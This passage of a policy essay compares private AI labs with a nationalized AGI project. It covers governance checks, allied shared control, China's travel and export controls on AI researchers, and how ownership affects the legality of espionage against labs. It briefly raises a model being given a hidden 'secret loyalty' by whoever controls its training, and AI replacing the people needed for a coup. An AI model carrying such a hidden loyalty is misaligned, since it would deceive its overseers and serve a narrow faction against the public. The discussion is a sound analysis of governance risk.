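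He writes that the labs' special governance "collapsed the first time" anyone tested it. He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board gave way when the staff revolted over the firing of Sam Altman. That failure is serious because removing the chief executive was the board's most important power.

Forethought's later *AGI and World Government* (2026) supports part of this. It considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI improves it so fast that the project ends up governing the world. Corporate governance was never meant for political power, and a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the shareholders kept control, they would be a small fraction of society. These weaknesses make a government-led project more desirable in that scenario, though the note doesn't claim that it is better overall.

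Aschenbrenner wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He concedes that almost nobody has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. His argument therefore depends on trusting institutions to adapt, within a few years, to something they have never handled.

### What would stop a government, and what would stop a company

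| Check | On a private lab | On a single government project |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger force | The government can shut it down or seize it | None inside the country |
| Rivals | Other labs can expose it or overtake it | Foreign projects only |
| Courts | The government enforces their orders | The executive has to obey orders against itself |
| Congress | Can regulate it and demand its records | Controls its budget but may see little of its work |
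| Voters | No direct say | Can replace the president |
| Staff | Can quit, often for a rival | Can refuse orders or quit |
| Other countries | Can restrict its sales | Can withhold chipmaking machines or threaten force |

The government is the best check on a private company. *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling, because the state has far more force and can watch the company or take it over. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed how fast the government can act. But officials have to notice the danger in time, which could be hard if a lab advanced quickly using unreleased models. They also have to be willing to stop it, so this check would disappear if the company's executive and the president were working together.

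A government project would have no stronger force inside the country to restrain it. Forethought asks what, concretely, would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Aschenbrenner's answer is the habit of obeying the law, and there is good evidence that this habit exists. Truman commanded the army, yet he gave back the steel mills when the Supreme Court, which had no forces of its own, ruled against him. The government's record of obeying the law is weaker where the public could see less, as when the NSA collected phone records.

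The two-century record also comes from only one country. Argentina modeled much of its 1853 constitution on the American one and had six coups between 1930 and 1976. Aschenbrenner's list of safeguards includes norms as well as laws, so Argentina's history doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the written limits on a project would matter less than the people who enforced them.

A footnote in his own essay points to a bigger problem. If a chief executive could stage a coup without employees because AI had replaced them, a president with the same AI could stage one without generals. The American record comes from armed forces made up of people who could refuse orders. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for the same reason. They can't replace the people a president would need to read critics' email or arrest judges, while AI could do much of the work of a secret police.

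Automation would also weaken staff as a check on private labs, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer them. But a private lab would still be constrained by its government and competitors, while a national project would be constrained only by foreign states. Several private labs under a strong, lawful government therefore look safer than a single government project. If the government is too weak or too slow to control the labs, Aschenbrenner's fear of executives becomes more serious.

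If the government itself is the danger, private labs offer some protection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and fight the blacklisting in court, whereas the head of a government project who refused could be fired. This protection is limited, though. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid companies from keeping any data about how agencies use their models, so a lab might never learn that officials were breaking its rules.

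### Objections from left and right in 2026

The 2026 debate over public ownership did not follow party lines. It was mostly about who should own AI, whereas Forethought's objection is about how many projects there should be. Five government-owned labs would address much of Forethought's objection but none of the free-market objection to government ownership.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) makes the free-market case against both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He objects that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, whereas officials would have to choose the firms, technical approaches and acceptable uses. He also fears for free speech, and would address concerns about AI through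 broad taxes and generally applicable rules. This is a strong argument against having one group of managers pick every research direction. It is less useful for deciding how to protect a lab from foreign spies, which competition hasn't achieved.

David Sacks worries more about censorship. According to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), Sacks told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that they should fear a central government AI even more. Such a system could "curate reality" by rewriting history, and could make benefits depend on approved behavior. He warned that America could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. A private monopoly could also distort what people read, but it could not cut off their benefits unless the government let it.

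Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that even part-ownership would corrupt the government's other roles. Regulators might go easy on a company in which the government held shares, and officials might get access to user data they could not otherwise obtain. A president could push companies to serve political goals in the name of protecting the public's investment. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign of how officials use the powers they already have.

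Others, including Ackerman on the left, consider company executives the greater threat. On the right, Lichtenberg reports, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has attacked the power of a handful of unelected technologists. Senator Sanders argued for his fund partly by saying that public shares would let the government block decisions that harm Americans.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders present public ownership as a democratic check. They propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, while local or regional utilities would own the data centers and sell access. They expect Congress to supervise the labs more rigorously than venture capitalists have, and they want the models to be open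 and transparent.

Their plan would spread power more widely than a secret project, but largely because it is open, and openness conflicts with keeping the weights secret. Public ownership also checks power only if Congress or the voters actually control the owner. Huddleston and DeHaven's example of a president pressuring companies that the government partly owns shows how easily control could pass to one person instead.

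### One base model and many firms

Forethought's most developed idea for limiting a single project is to restrict it to pretraining a general model and testing that model for catastrophic risks. The project could not sell products. Many private companies would adapt the model to particular uses and compete to sell access to it.

The project would have fewer chances to charge monopoly prices or shape what people see, and American labs would no longer race each other to train larger models. Much of the security benefit could remain if the companies adapted the model remotely while the weights stayed inside the project's enclaves. The companies would still give spies more ways to get in, and their public products would still be vulnerable to distillation.

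The project would probably still need to train AI research agents for its own use, so it would keep the most powerful systems even if it never sold them. The companies would also depend on the project's permission, so an administration could threaten to cut off a company that criticized it, much as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts.

A related rule would require a leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, the buyers would be roughly a year behind. The rule would limit the concentration of power by keeping several capable developers in business, but each sale would weaken security by giving thieves another place to steal a nearly current model.

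### Legal limits on the project

Congress could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and require it to share its risk assessments widely. Forethought considers such rules a weaker safeguard than competition. A company sells its models because it would otherwise lose customers, while a government project would sell them only because policy required it to, and officials can change policy.

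Limits in an executive document are especially easy to undo. American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Defense Department directive that a later secretary could rescind. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends putting rules into Congress's annual defense and intelligence bills. It also recommends drafting a plan in advance for a government project with a mixed governing board, outside audits and an expiry date, because officials will probably design any such project in a hurry during a crisis.

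An expiry date is the most promising of these limits because the project's leaders would lose their authority unless Congress renewed it, whereas under most limits they keep it unless someone stops them. But the weights would still exist after the authority lapsed, and someone would have to make the leaders hand them over.

Another proposal is to train government AI to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the restraint that human soldiers provide. Developers would have to decide which laws the AI follows and how it judges disputed orders. The people who control training could also remove the restraint or add a secret loyalty, unless outsiders could inspect the model.

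### Shared control with allies

If no force inside the country can restrain a national project, the country's allies might. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organization modeled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* calls Intelsat proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. However, satellites that carried telephone calls gave their owners much less power than AGI would.

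The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as changing the model's basic instructions or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least six founders.

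Washington therefore could not change the AI's loyalties without the support of five allies, and under the draft treaty the AI's instructions should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. The allies could not force a major decision on Washington, because together they would have at most 48 percent of the vote. These rules would do more to protect the allies from a captured American government than to help them correct one.

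The design backs up the votes with technology. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and half the data centers would be in the United States, where American troops could seize them. Every founder would therefore have access to kill switches that shut the data centers down. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy those. The United States would then keep its share even if the others destroyed theirs.

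On the same page, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because AI progress may be less explosive and ordinary commercial pressure may solve alignment. Sharing control could also weaken security, as Forethought acknowledges and the Fuchs case suggests.

Aschenbrenner suggests an alliance like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Congress, most of whose members knew nothing about the agreement, cut off cooperation with Britain in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1948 Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use. A public, Senate-approved treaty would be harder to abandon, but Britain's experience suggests that allies would also need to control something the United States could not easily do without, such as the Dutch machines that print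 advanced chips.

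## Chinese state controls on AI developers and researchers

China is not known to have a national AI project, though Americans who favor one usually do so because of China. Private companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, build China's best models and compete for users and staff. The state mostly leaves their ownership alone but tries to control where their researchers travel, what the researchers tell foreigners and whom the companies sell to.

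Anyone can read the published laws, but most of what outsiders know about limits on individual researchers comes from press reports with unnamed sources.

| Control | Leak it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before foreign travel | Staff hired away, secrets carried out | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for breaking export rules | Secrets carried out | Regulation, in force September 2026 |
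| State secrets law | Secrets carried out | Law, revised 2024 |
| Counter-espionage law | Secrets carried out, networks breached | Law, revised 2023 |
| Technology export list | Methods sold or transferred | Official list, widened in 2020 |
| Review of foreign takeovers | Firms sold | Official measures, used on Manus in 2026 |
| Rules on overseas investment | Firms or assets moved abroad | Regulation, in force July 2026 |
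| Network security grades | Networks breached | Law, in force since 2017 |
| State shares and Party branches | None directly | Company records, law and Party rules |

### Travel limits

The first reports concerned DeepSeek and came soon after its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Three people familiar with the company told The Information that its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, is based, had begun screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. High-Flyer was holding key employees' passports, according to NDTV's summary of the report. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the limits. A company might keep passports just to stop rivals from hiring its staff.

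Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The sources did not say which jobs or ranks the requirement covered. China had restricted academics and managers of state-owned companies in this way for years, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), but extending the practice so far into private firms was new.

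In September, officials extended the limits to the families of certain AI and chip executives. Their spouses and children now need approval to go abroad, even briefly, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of another Bloomberg report. It is unclear how many families the rule covers. Its purpose is presumably to make executives more likely to return from trips abroad, since their families would still be in China. The rule gives officials the kind of leverage through relatives that Harris and Harris described, but before anyone has left.

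### What the published law allows

The regulation that took effect on September 15 is narrower. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. These bans have no fixed time limit, whereas two other kinds of exit ban in the same article last six months to three years, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*.

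Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the regulation as creating no new system of exit approvals and not allowing officials to stop people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. But Bloomberg's sources describe something close to that, which they say began months before the regulation took effect. If both accounts are right, the approvals rest on some other power, or on people being afraid to refuse when officials tell them to ask first. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's column, had found no reported use of the new exit ban by November 6.

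Two older laws cover secrets more broadly. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security, and to cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, people with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and their travel and employment remain restricted for a period after they leave the job.

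China's definition of a state secret, unlike American classification rules, can cover information that the government had no part in producing. The Chinese state therefore has less need to own a lab before declaring the lab's methods secret. There is no publicly known case of it doing this at a frontier lab, though such a case might itself be secret.

The government has considered stricter controls. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One unnamed source said officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law.

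China also uses export law to control AI methods. In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to its list of technologies that need an export license. ByteDance could no longer sell its algorithm to an American buyer without the Chinese government's approval.

### The Manus sale

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, tested whether a company could escape these controls by leaving China. Its founders moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. In March 2026, China's planning agency summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them and told them not to leave the country. The Financial Times attributed this account to three unnamed people, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts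 Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On April 27 the agency, without giving a reason, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says Beijing had never publicly used its foreign investment security review before. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that the deal was off and that it would operate independently again.

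Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, infers that regulators considered where the company had developed its technology and recruited its engineers, rather than its Singapore address. This made the control effective against a sale, though it couldn't undo anything Meta had already learned. The control also depended on the two founders traveling to Beijing, so other founders may decide to leave China sooner or start their companies abroad.

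On July 1, the government gained the power to review overseas investments and asset transfers on security grounds, order investors to sell their shares, and fine those who don't comply, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### State shares and Party branches

The state owns small stakes in some AI companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. City government funds have invested in Z.ai. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and Party rules call for a branch wherever three or more members work.

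These arrangements give officials influence and probably information. The state's stake in ByteDance seems mainly to concern what the company's apps show people. There is little sign that a state presence in a company stops insiders from causing harm. In 2024, with the state's director in place, a ByteDance intern deliberately disrupted the training of one of the company's models. ByteDance responded as a private company in any country might, by firing the intern and suing for about $1.1 million.

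### Have the controls worked?

It is too early to measure the effect of the travel limits. DeepSeek's researchers have built their careers largely in China, but they did so before any reported limits, so their careers are not evidence that the limits work.

Some researchers were also returning to China voluntarily. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. (He shares his name with the researcher who left Anthropic for Google.) Researchers considering such a move now have to ask whether they would need permission for every later trip abroad. Bloomberg's September report suggested that ambitious Chinese researchers might have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). A rule that keeps a senior engineer in the country could therefore cause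 China to lose several younger ones, who are easier for foreign universities and labs to attract. Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, similarly told a Singapore newspaper that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks", as Nusca reports.

Exit controls also don't stop a lab's domestic competitors from hiring its staff. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's models, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in 2025 to lead its AI work. The government may not mind, since the knowledge stays in China, but secrets are harder to keep from spies when several labs know them.

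Limits on researchers' travel do not protect company networks. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Chinese law had required network operators to meet graded security standards since 2017. The lapse suggests that even legally required standards achieve little if nobody checks in time whether a fast-growing company meets them. This is only one case, and the database held logs, not model weights.

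According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, Chinese data was leaving the country through ordinary use of a foreign product, which an exit ban could not prevent.

There is no confirmed public case of a foreign intelligence service stealing methods or weights from a Chinese lab. This is weak evidence of good security, as it is for American labs.

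### Guarding the people and publishing the models

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Anyone abroad can therefore download a DeepSeek model, even though an engineer who worked on it may need permission to attend a foreign conference.

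Restricting researchers can make sense even when their models are public, because the people who built a model can go on to build better ones after it becomes outdated. DeepSeek has also published some of its methods, but papers leave out much of what a lab knows, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. A competitor can get that knowledge by hiring the lab's staff.

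The labs also gain from publishing their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that open releases attract investors and staff, and that they suit companies with too few chips to serve many users while training new models. The releases also put Chinese technology into foreign products and undercut American prices. Webster thinks Beijing could stop them but has so far judged their risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely, but thinks that models good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests might.

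Some labs began closing their best models in 2026, apparently to earn revenue. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud service, and Z.ai did not release the weights of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes both decisions to the need for revenue. Alibaba later kept Qwen3.7-Max closed but continued to publish weaker models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Companies still released the weights of other models, and Webster lists DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 among them.

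The government might also limit foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Officials discussed this at the mid-2026 meetings, two of Reuters' sources said, though the limits would perhaps apply only to future models. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed three tiers of control, and an official journal of China's highest court published a summary. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would have to stay private or inside China. In a July 17 speech, however, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also for security and control. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government has not decided. No limit on foreign access appears to have taken effect by early December.

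American labs can learn a limited amount about security from Chinese labs that publish their weights, because those labs have to protect a model only until its release. China's controls on people would also do little to prevent the remote theft of an unreleased model, which was Aschenbrenner's worst case. If Chinese labs stop publishing their best models, they will have to protect the weights indefinitely, as American labs do, and DeepSeek's exposed database is a reason to doubt that they are ready.

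### What a constitutional democracy could copy

China tightened control over AI staff while at least five labs, most of them privately owned, continued to compete. So a state can control AI staff more strictly without merging or buying labs. The American government could also vet staff and limit access at several labs, as Nevo and others propose, without China's travel limits.

The United States has its own versions of some Chinese controls, including export rules on foreign employees and a federal committee that reviews foreign takeovers. Zhou considers the Chinese and American takeover reviews broadly comparable. But companies can challenge the American one in court. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. In the Chinese review, Meta and Manus received a one-sentence notice.

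Other Chinese measures would be unlawful in most constitutional democracies, at least as standing rules for a whole profession:

- **Exit approval because of someone's job.** The U.S. Supreme Court has treated the freedom to travel abroad as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects since 1958. In 1981 it did let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. That ruling turned on what Agee had done, not on what he knew.
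- **Exit approval for spouses and children.** They hold no secrets, and the rule works by treating them as security for someone else's return.
- **Bans without notice or a real chance to appeal.** A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the American no-fly list violated due process because people on it couldn't find out why or respond effectively.
- **Party branches inside companies.** A ruling party with a legal right to organize in every firm would be incompatible with free political competition.

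In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a case very similar to China's travel restrictions on AI researchers. Russia had refused a passport to Bartik, a former rocket engineer who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, because he had once had access to state secrets. The court pointed out that he could have passed on secrets without leaving the country. That reasoning applies even more to AI researchers, who can share what they know by phone.

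The United States has come closest to the Chinese approach in its treatment of foreigners. Officials held Qian Xuesen for five years partly so that his knowledge of rockets would become outdated, but this did little good. Federal regulations still let officials stop foreign citizens from leaving if an enemy could use their scientific training against the United States in war. If officials used this power on Chinese AI researchers today, students in Beijing who were thinking of coming to America would quickly hear about it and might decide not to come.

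## How government ownership changes the legitimacy of espionage

Both China and the United States expect foreign governments to spy on their AI developers, but governments don't condemn all spying equally. For more than a decade, the United States has argued that states may steal each other's secrets for national security but may not steal a company's secrets to help its competitors. By that standard, nationalizing a lab would make spying on it easier to justify.

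### The norm against commercial espionage

President Obama's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (White House, 2014) allowed American agencies that intercept communications and data to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or friendly countries. They could not do so to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden revoked most of the directive in 2022 but kept this rule (White House, 2022).

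That May, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing secrets from solar and steel companies. In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced a "common understanding" that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limited the promise to theft "for commercial advantage", but Xi, speaking through an interpreter, did not mention a purpose. The agreed text, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, includes the limit.

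Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted nearly the same wording. Obama said the United States had drafted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The pledge is not legally binding, but Paltiel wrote in *G20 Communiqué Agrees on Language to Not Conduct Cyber Economic Espionage* that it might help victims justify a response.

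The norm depends on the thief's purpose, and the victim's ownership is mostly evidence of that purpose. This leaves a large gap in the protection of private labs. A Chinese service that copied an American lab's weights only for the army would not break the promise, and the American rule would let the NSA take a Chinese lab's weights for national security. If the Chinese service also gave the weights to Chinese companies, as Harris and Harris expect, the United States could call the theft a breach. China could reply that it wanted the model for defense, and American claims that AI will decide wars make that reply more convincing.

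The norm's record is mixed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but it dated the start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The 2014 charges or a reorganization of China's military might explain the fall just as well as the promise does. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publicly backed the accusation.

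A later briefing for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, concluded that the threat was "more significant than ever". It is hard to say how much more theft there would have been without the norm against economic cyberespionage. The norm has given victims a common basis for complaint, but it hasn't reliably protected companies.

### What international law forbids

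No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general. The most influential account of how existing law applies to hacking is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a nonbinding document that legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. According to its Rule 32, cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, but the method used might.

Jensen (2017), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, describes how the experts disagreed about methods of espionage. Most thought that copying data remotely broke no rule, while a few thought that a severe enough theft could. Most thought that a spy who entered a country and plugged a USB drive into a government system would violate that country's sovereignty, but the rest considered espionage an exception to sovereignty.

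On the majority view, hackers in Beijing could copy an American lab's weights over the internet without violating international law, but a Chinese agent who copied them inside the data center would violate American sovereignty. An air gap pushes thieves toward the second method, which more lawyers consider unlawful.

Critics of the manual think the remote theft is unlawful too. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that a state exercises its power on foreign territory when it breaks into a server there, even if it causes no damage. He compares this to a plane crossing a border without permission, which is unlawful even if it does no harm. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, senior State Department officials called its presence a clear violation of American sovereignty and international law, although nobody alleged any damage.

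In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, issued a statement supporting the critics. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) supports the statement and argues that international law prohibits espionage abroad by any method, but acknowledges that most scholars disagree.

Governments also disagree about whether cyber espionage violates international law. France regards any unauthorized penetration of its systems by a state as a breach of sovereignty. Austria thinks industrial espionage against companies may also breach sovereignty, according to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. China has said that no state should engage in cyber espionage against others, but the activities of its own hackers make that position hard to believe. The United States, Canada and New Zealand hold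 that international law does not regulate pure espionage.

If the United States considers remote spying lawful, its objection to the theft of a model rests mainly on the norm against stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage. It would largely lose that objection by nationalizing the lab.

International law might give a government lab slightly more protection than a private one. According to the Tallinn Manual, a hack can violate sovereignty by interfering with an inherently governmental function, even if it damages nothing. Spying on a company doesn't meet that test, according to Just Security. Austria gives the example of a foreign ministry that has to shut down and clean its computers after a break-in. A government whose military AI project had to stop work for weeks after a hack could make a similar claim, though no court has decided whether AI research counts as a governmental function.

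### The same theft under three owners

Suppose Chinese military hackers remotely copy the weights of the best American model and damage nothing. The table compares the American government's position under three kinds of ownership.

| | Private lab | Private lab with a defense contract | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim under the commercial norm | Strong if the thief meant to help companies | Disputed, because the model also has military users | Very weak |
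| Claim under international law | Only on the critics' view | Only on the critics' view | The same, but stronger if the break-in disrupts government work |
| Criminal charges | Trade secret and hacking laws | The same, plus secrecy laws for classified work | Secrecy and hacking laws |
| Sanctions | Available | Available | Available, but harder to justify |
| Trade remedies | Tariffs, bans on some imports | Weaker case | Little or no case |
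| Likely view abroad | Many states would object | Mixed | Mostly ordinary spying |

If the stolen model belonged to a private lab, the United States could present the theft as an attack on fair trade as well as on its security. It cited China's hacking of American companies as one reason for its 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods. The lab could also ask for a ban on imports made with its stolen secrets, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law allowing such bans does not cover digital transmissions. A ban might therefore keep out a robot that ran the stolen model, but not a chatbot on a foreign server.

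These remedies do not depend on the theft being illegal under international law. According to *Scenario 09* from NATO CCDCOE, the research center behind the Tallinn Manual, the prevailing view is that no customary rule specifically bans economic espionage. It is also unclear whether the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects companies from foreign spies.

Military contractors are traditional targets for spies, but the United States still prosecutes people who steal from them. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on Boeing's C-17 military transport plane. A military contractor can separate its military designs from its commercial ones, but a private AI lab with a defense contract may sell the same model to the Pentagon and the public. If China stole that model, it could say it wanted a military system, even if Chinese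 companies later used the model.

A lab that takes military contracts can lose much of its claim to be a purely commercial target long before anyone nationalizes it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four leading American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The US reaction to the theft of clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management suggests that officials would treat foreign spying on a government AI project as legitimate espionage. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in June 2015, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He added that the United States would have done the same if it could. Washington announced no sanctions over the breach.

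A government that nationalized AI development could still punish spying on the project. In 2021 the United States sanctioned Russia partly over the SolarWinds hack, and it has charged Chinese hackers over intrusions into the Treasury. But the government would have little basis for imposing tariffs, and allies whose own companies had lost nothing would have less reason to support its response. Complaining publicly could also reveal details of a secret project.

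Under all three owners, the victim probably could not take countermeasures, the strongest legal response. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* points out that the spying may be over by the time the victim can confidently say who did it. That is especially likely for model weights, because the thief needs to copy them only once. The victim can still expel diplomats or cut off trade, but these are weak penalties for stealing a model that might decide a war.

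### When a lab becomes a lawful target in war

Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack an object only if it is a military objective. It must meet two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

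The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this basic definition. Ownership is not part of the test, so a private weapons factory can be a lawful target, while a government museum normally is not. But a project that a government set up to win a military race would meet the first condition much more easily than a company that mostly sells chatbots. An attacker would have to show that the company's model was helping the armed forces, or that the armed forces intended to use it.

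The second condition, a definite advantage, is harder to meet for research. Stopping a training run whose result the military might use in two years offers a much more speculative advantage than disabling a data center that runs an enemy's air defenses. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a list of military objectives that included research centers for developing weapons, but governments never adopted it as law.

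An attacker must also avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commercial data centers may serve hospitals and banks as well as the military, so destroying one could cause a lot of civilian harm. A remote site that served only a government project would have less of this protection. Harris and Harris recommend a remote site to make spying harder, but it could also make a lawful strike easier. The scientists would still be civilians, so attackers would have to count their deaths when judging whether the harm was excessive.

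Private ownership may give little legal protection against a wartime cyberattack that erases a model's weights. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that data was not an "object" under the law of war, so the rules protecting civilian objects might not cover a private lab's weights. Other lawyers reject that view. The law of war also permits spying, so ownership would not affect whether stealing the weights during a war was legal.

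The United States interprets military objectives more broadly than most governments do, including some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. Under that interpretation, a private AI company vital to the wartime economy might be a lawful target even without a military contract.

Government ownership would not make it legal to bomb a lab in peacetime. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. It passed no such resolution after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Fewer states might therefore defend a declared military AI project after a strike, even if the strike was illegal.

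### Whether private status is worth keeping

If the labs are already important intelligence targets, the norm against commercial espionage may protect them very little. The Chinese military officers charged with hacking in 2014 never stood trial, and tariffs would not deter a state that expected a stolen model to decide a war. The norm could still deter less important thefts, where the political consequences might outweigh the expected gain, but it is probably least useful against the top-priority attack that Aschenbrenner fears most.

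Private ownership also limits what the US government can learn about the labs. Harris and Harris point out that American agencies may not freely spy on American companies, a restriction Chinese agencies don't face. They write that China may know more than Washington about OpenAI's most advanced work at any given time. A former lab researcher told them that some labs tried to stop staff from talking to the government.

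This is a serious problem, but the government does not have to own the labs to fix it. A lab can agree to let government specialists monitor its network, and Congress can require reports and inspections. Harris and Harris themselves want officials to have direct channels to lab researchers whether or not there is a national project.

Supporters of a declared project could also argue that attacks on it would be easier to deter. The government could announce that it would treat sabotage of the project like an attack on a military base, whereas rivals might doubt that the government would risk a war over a company's data center. Harris and Harris think sabotage is just as likely if the labs stay private, so they see little safety in avoiding a project.

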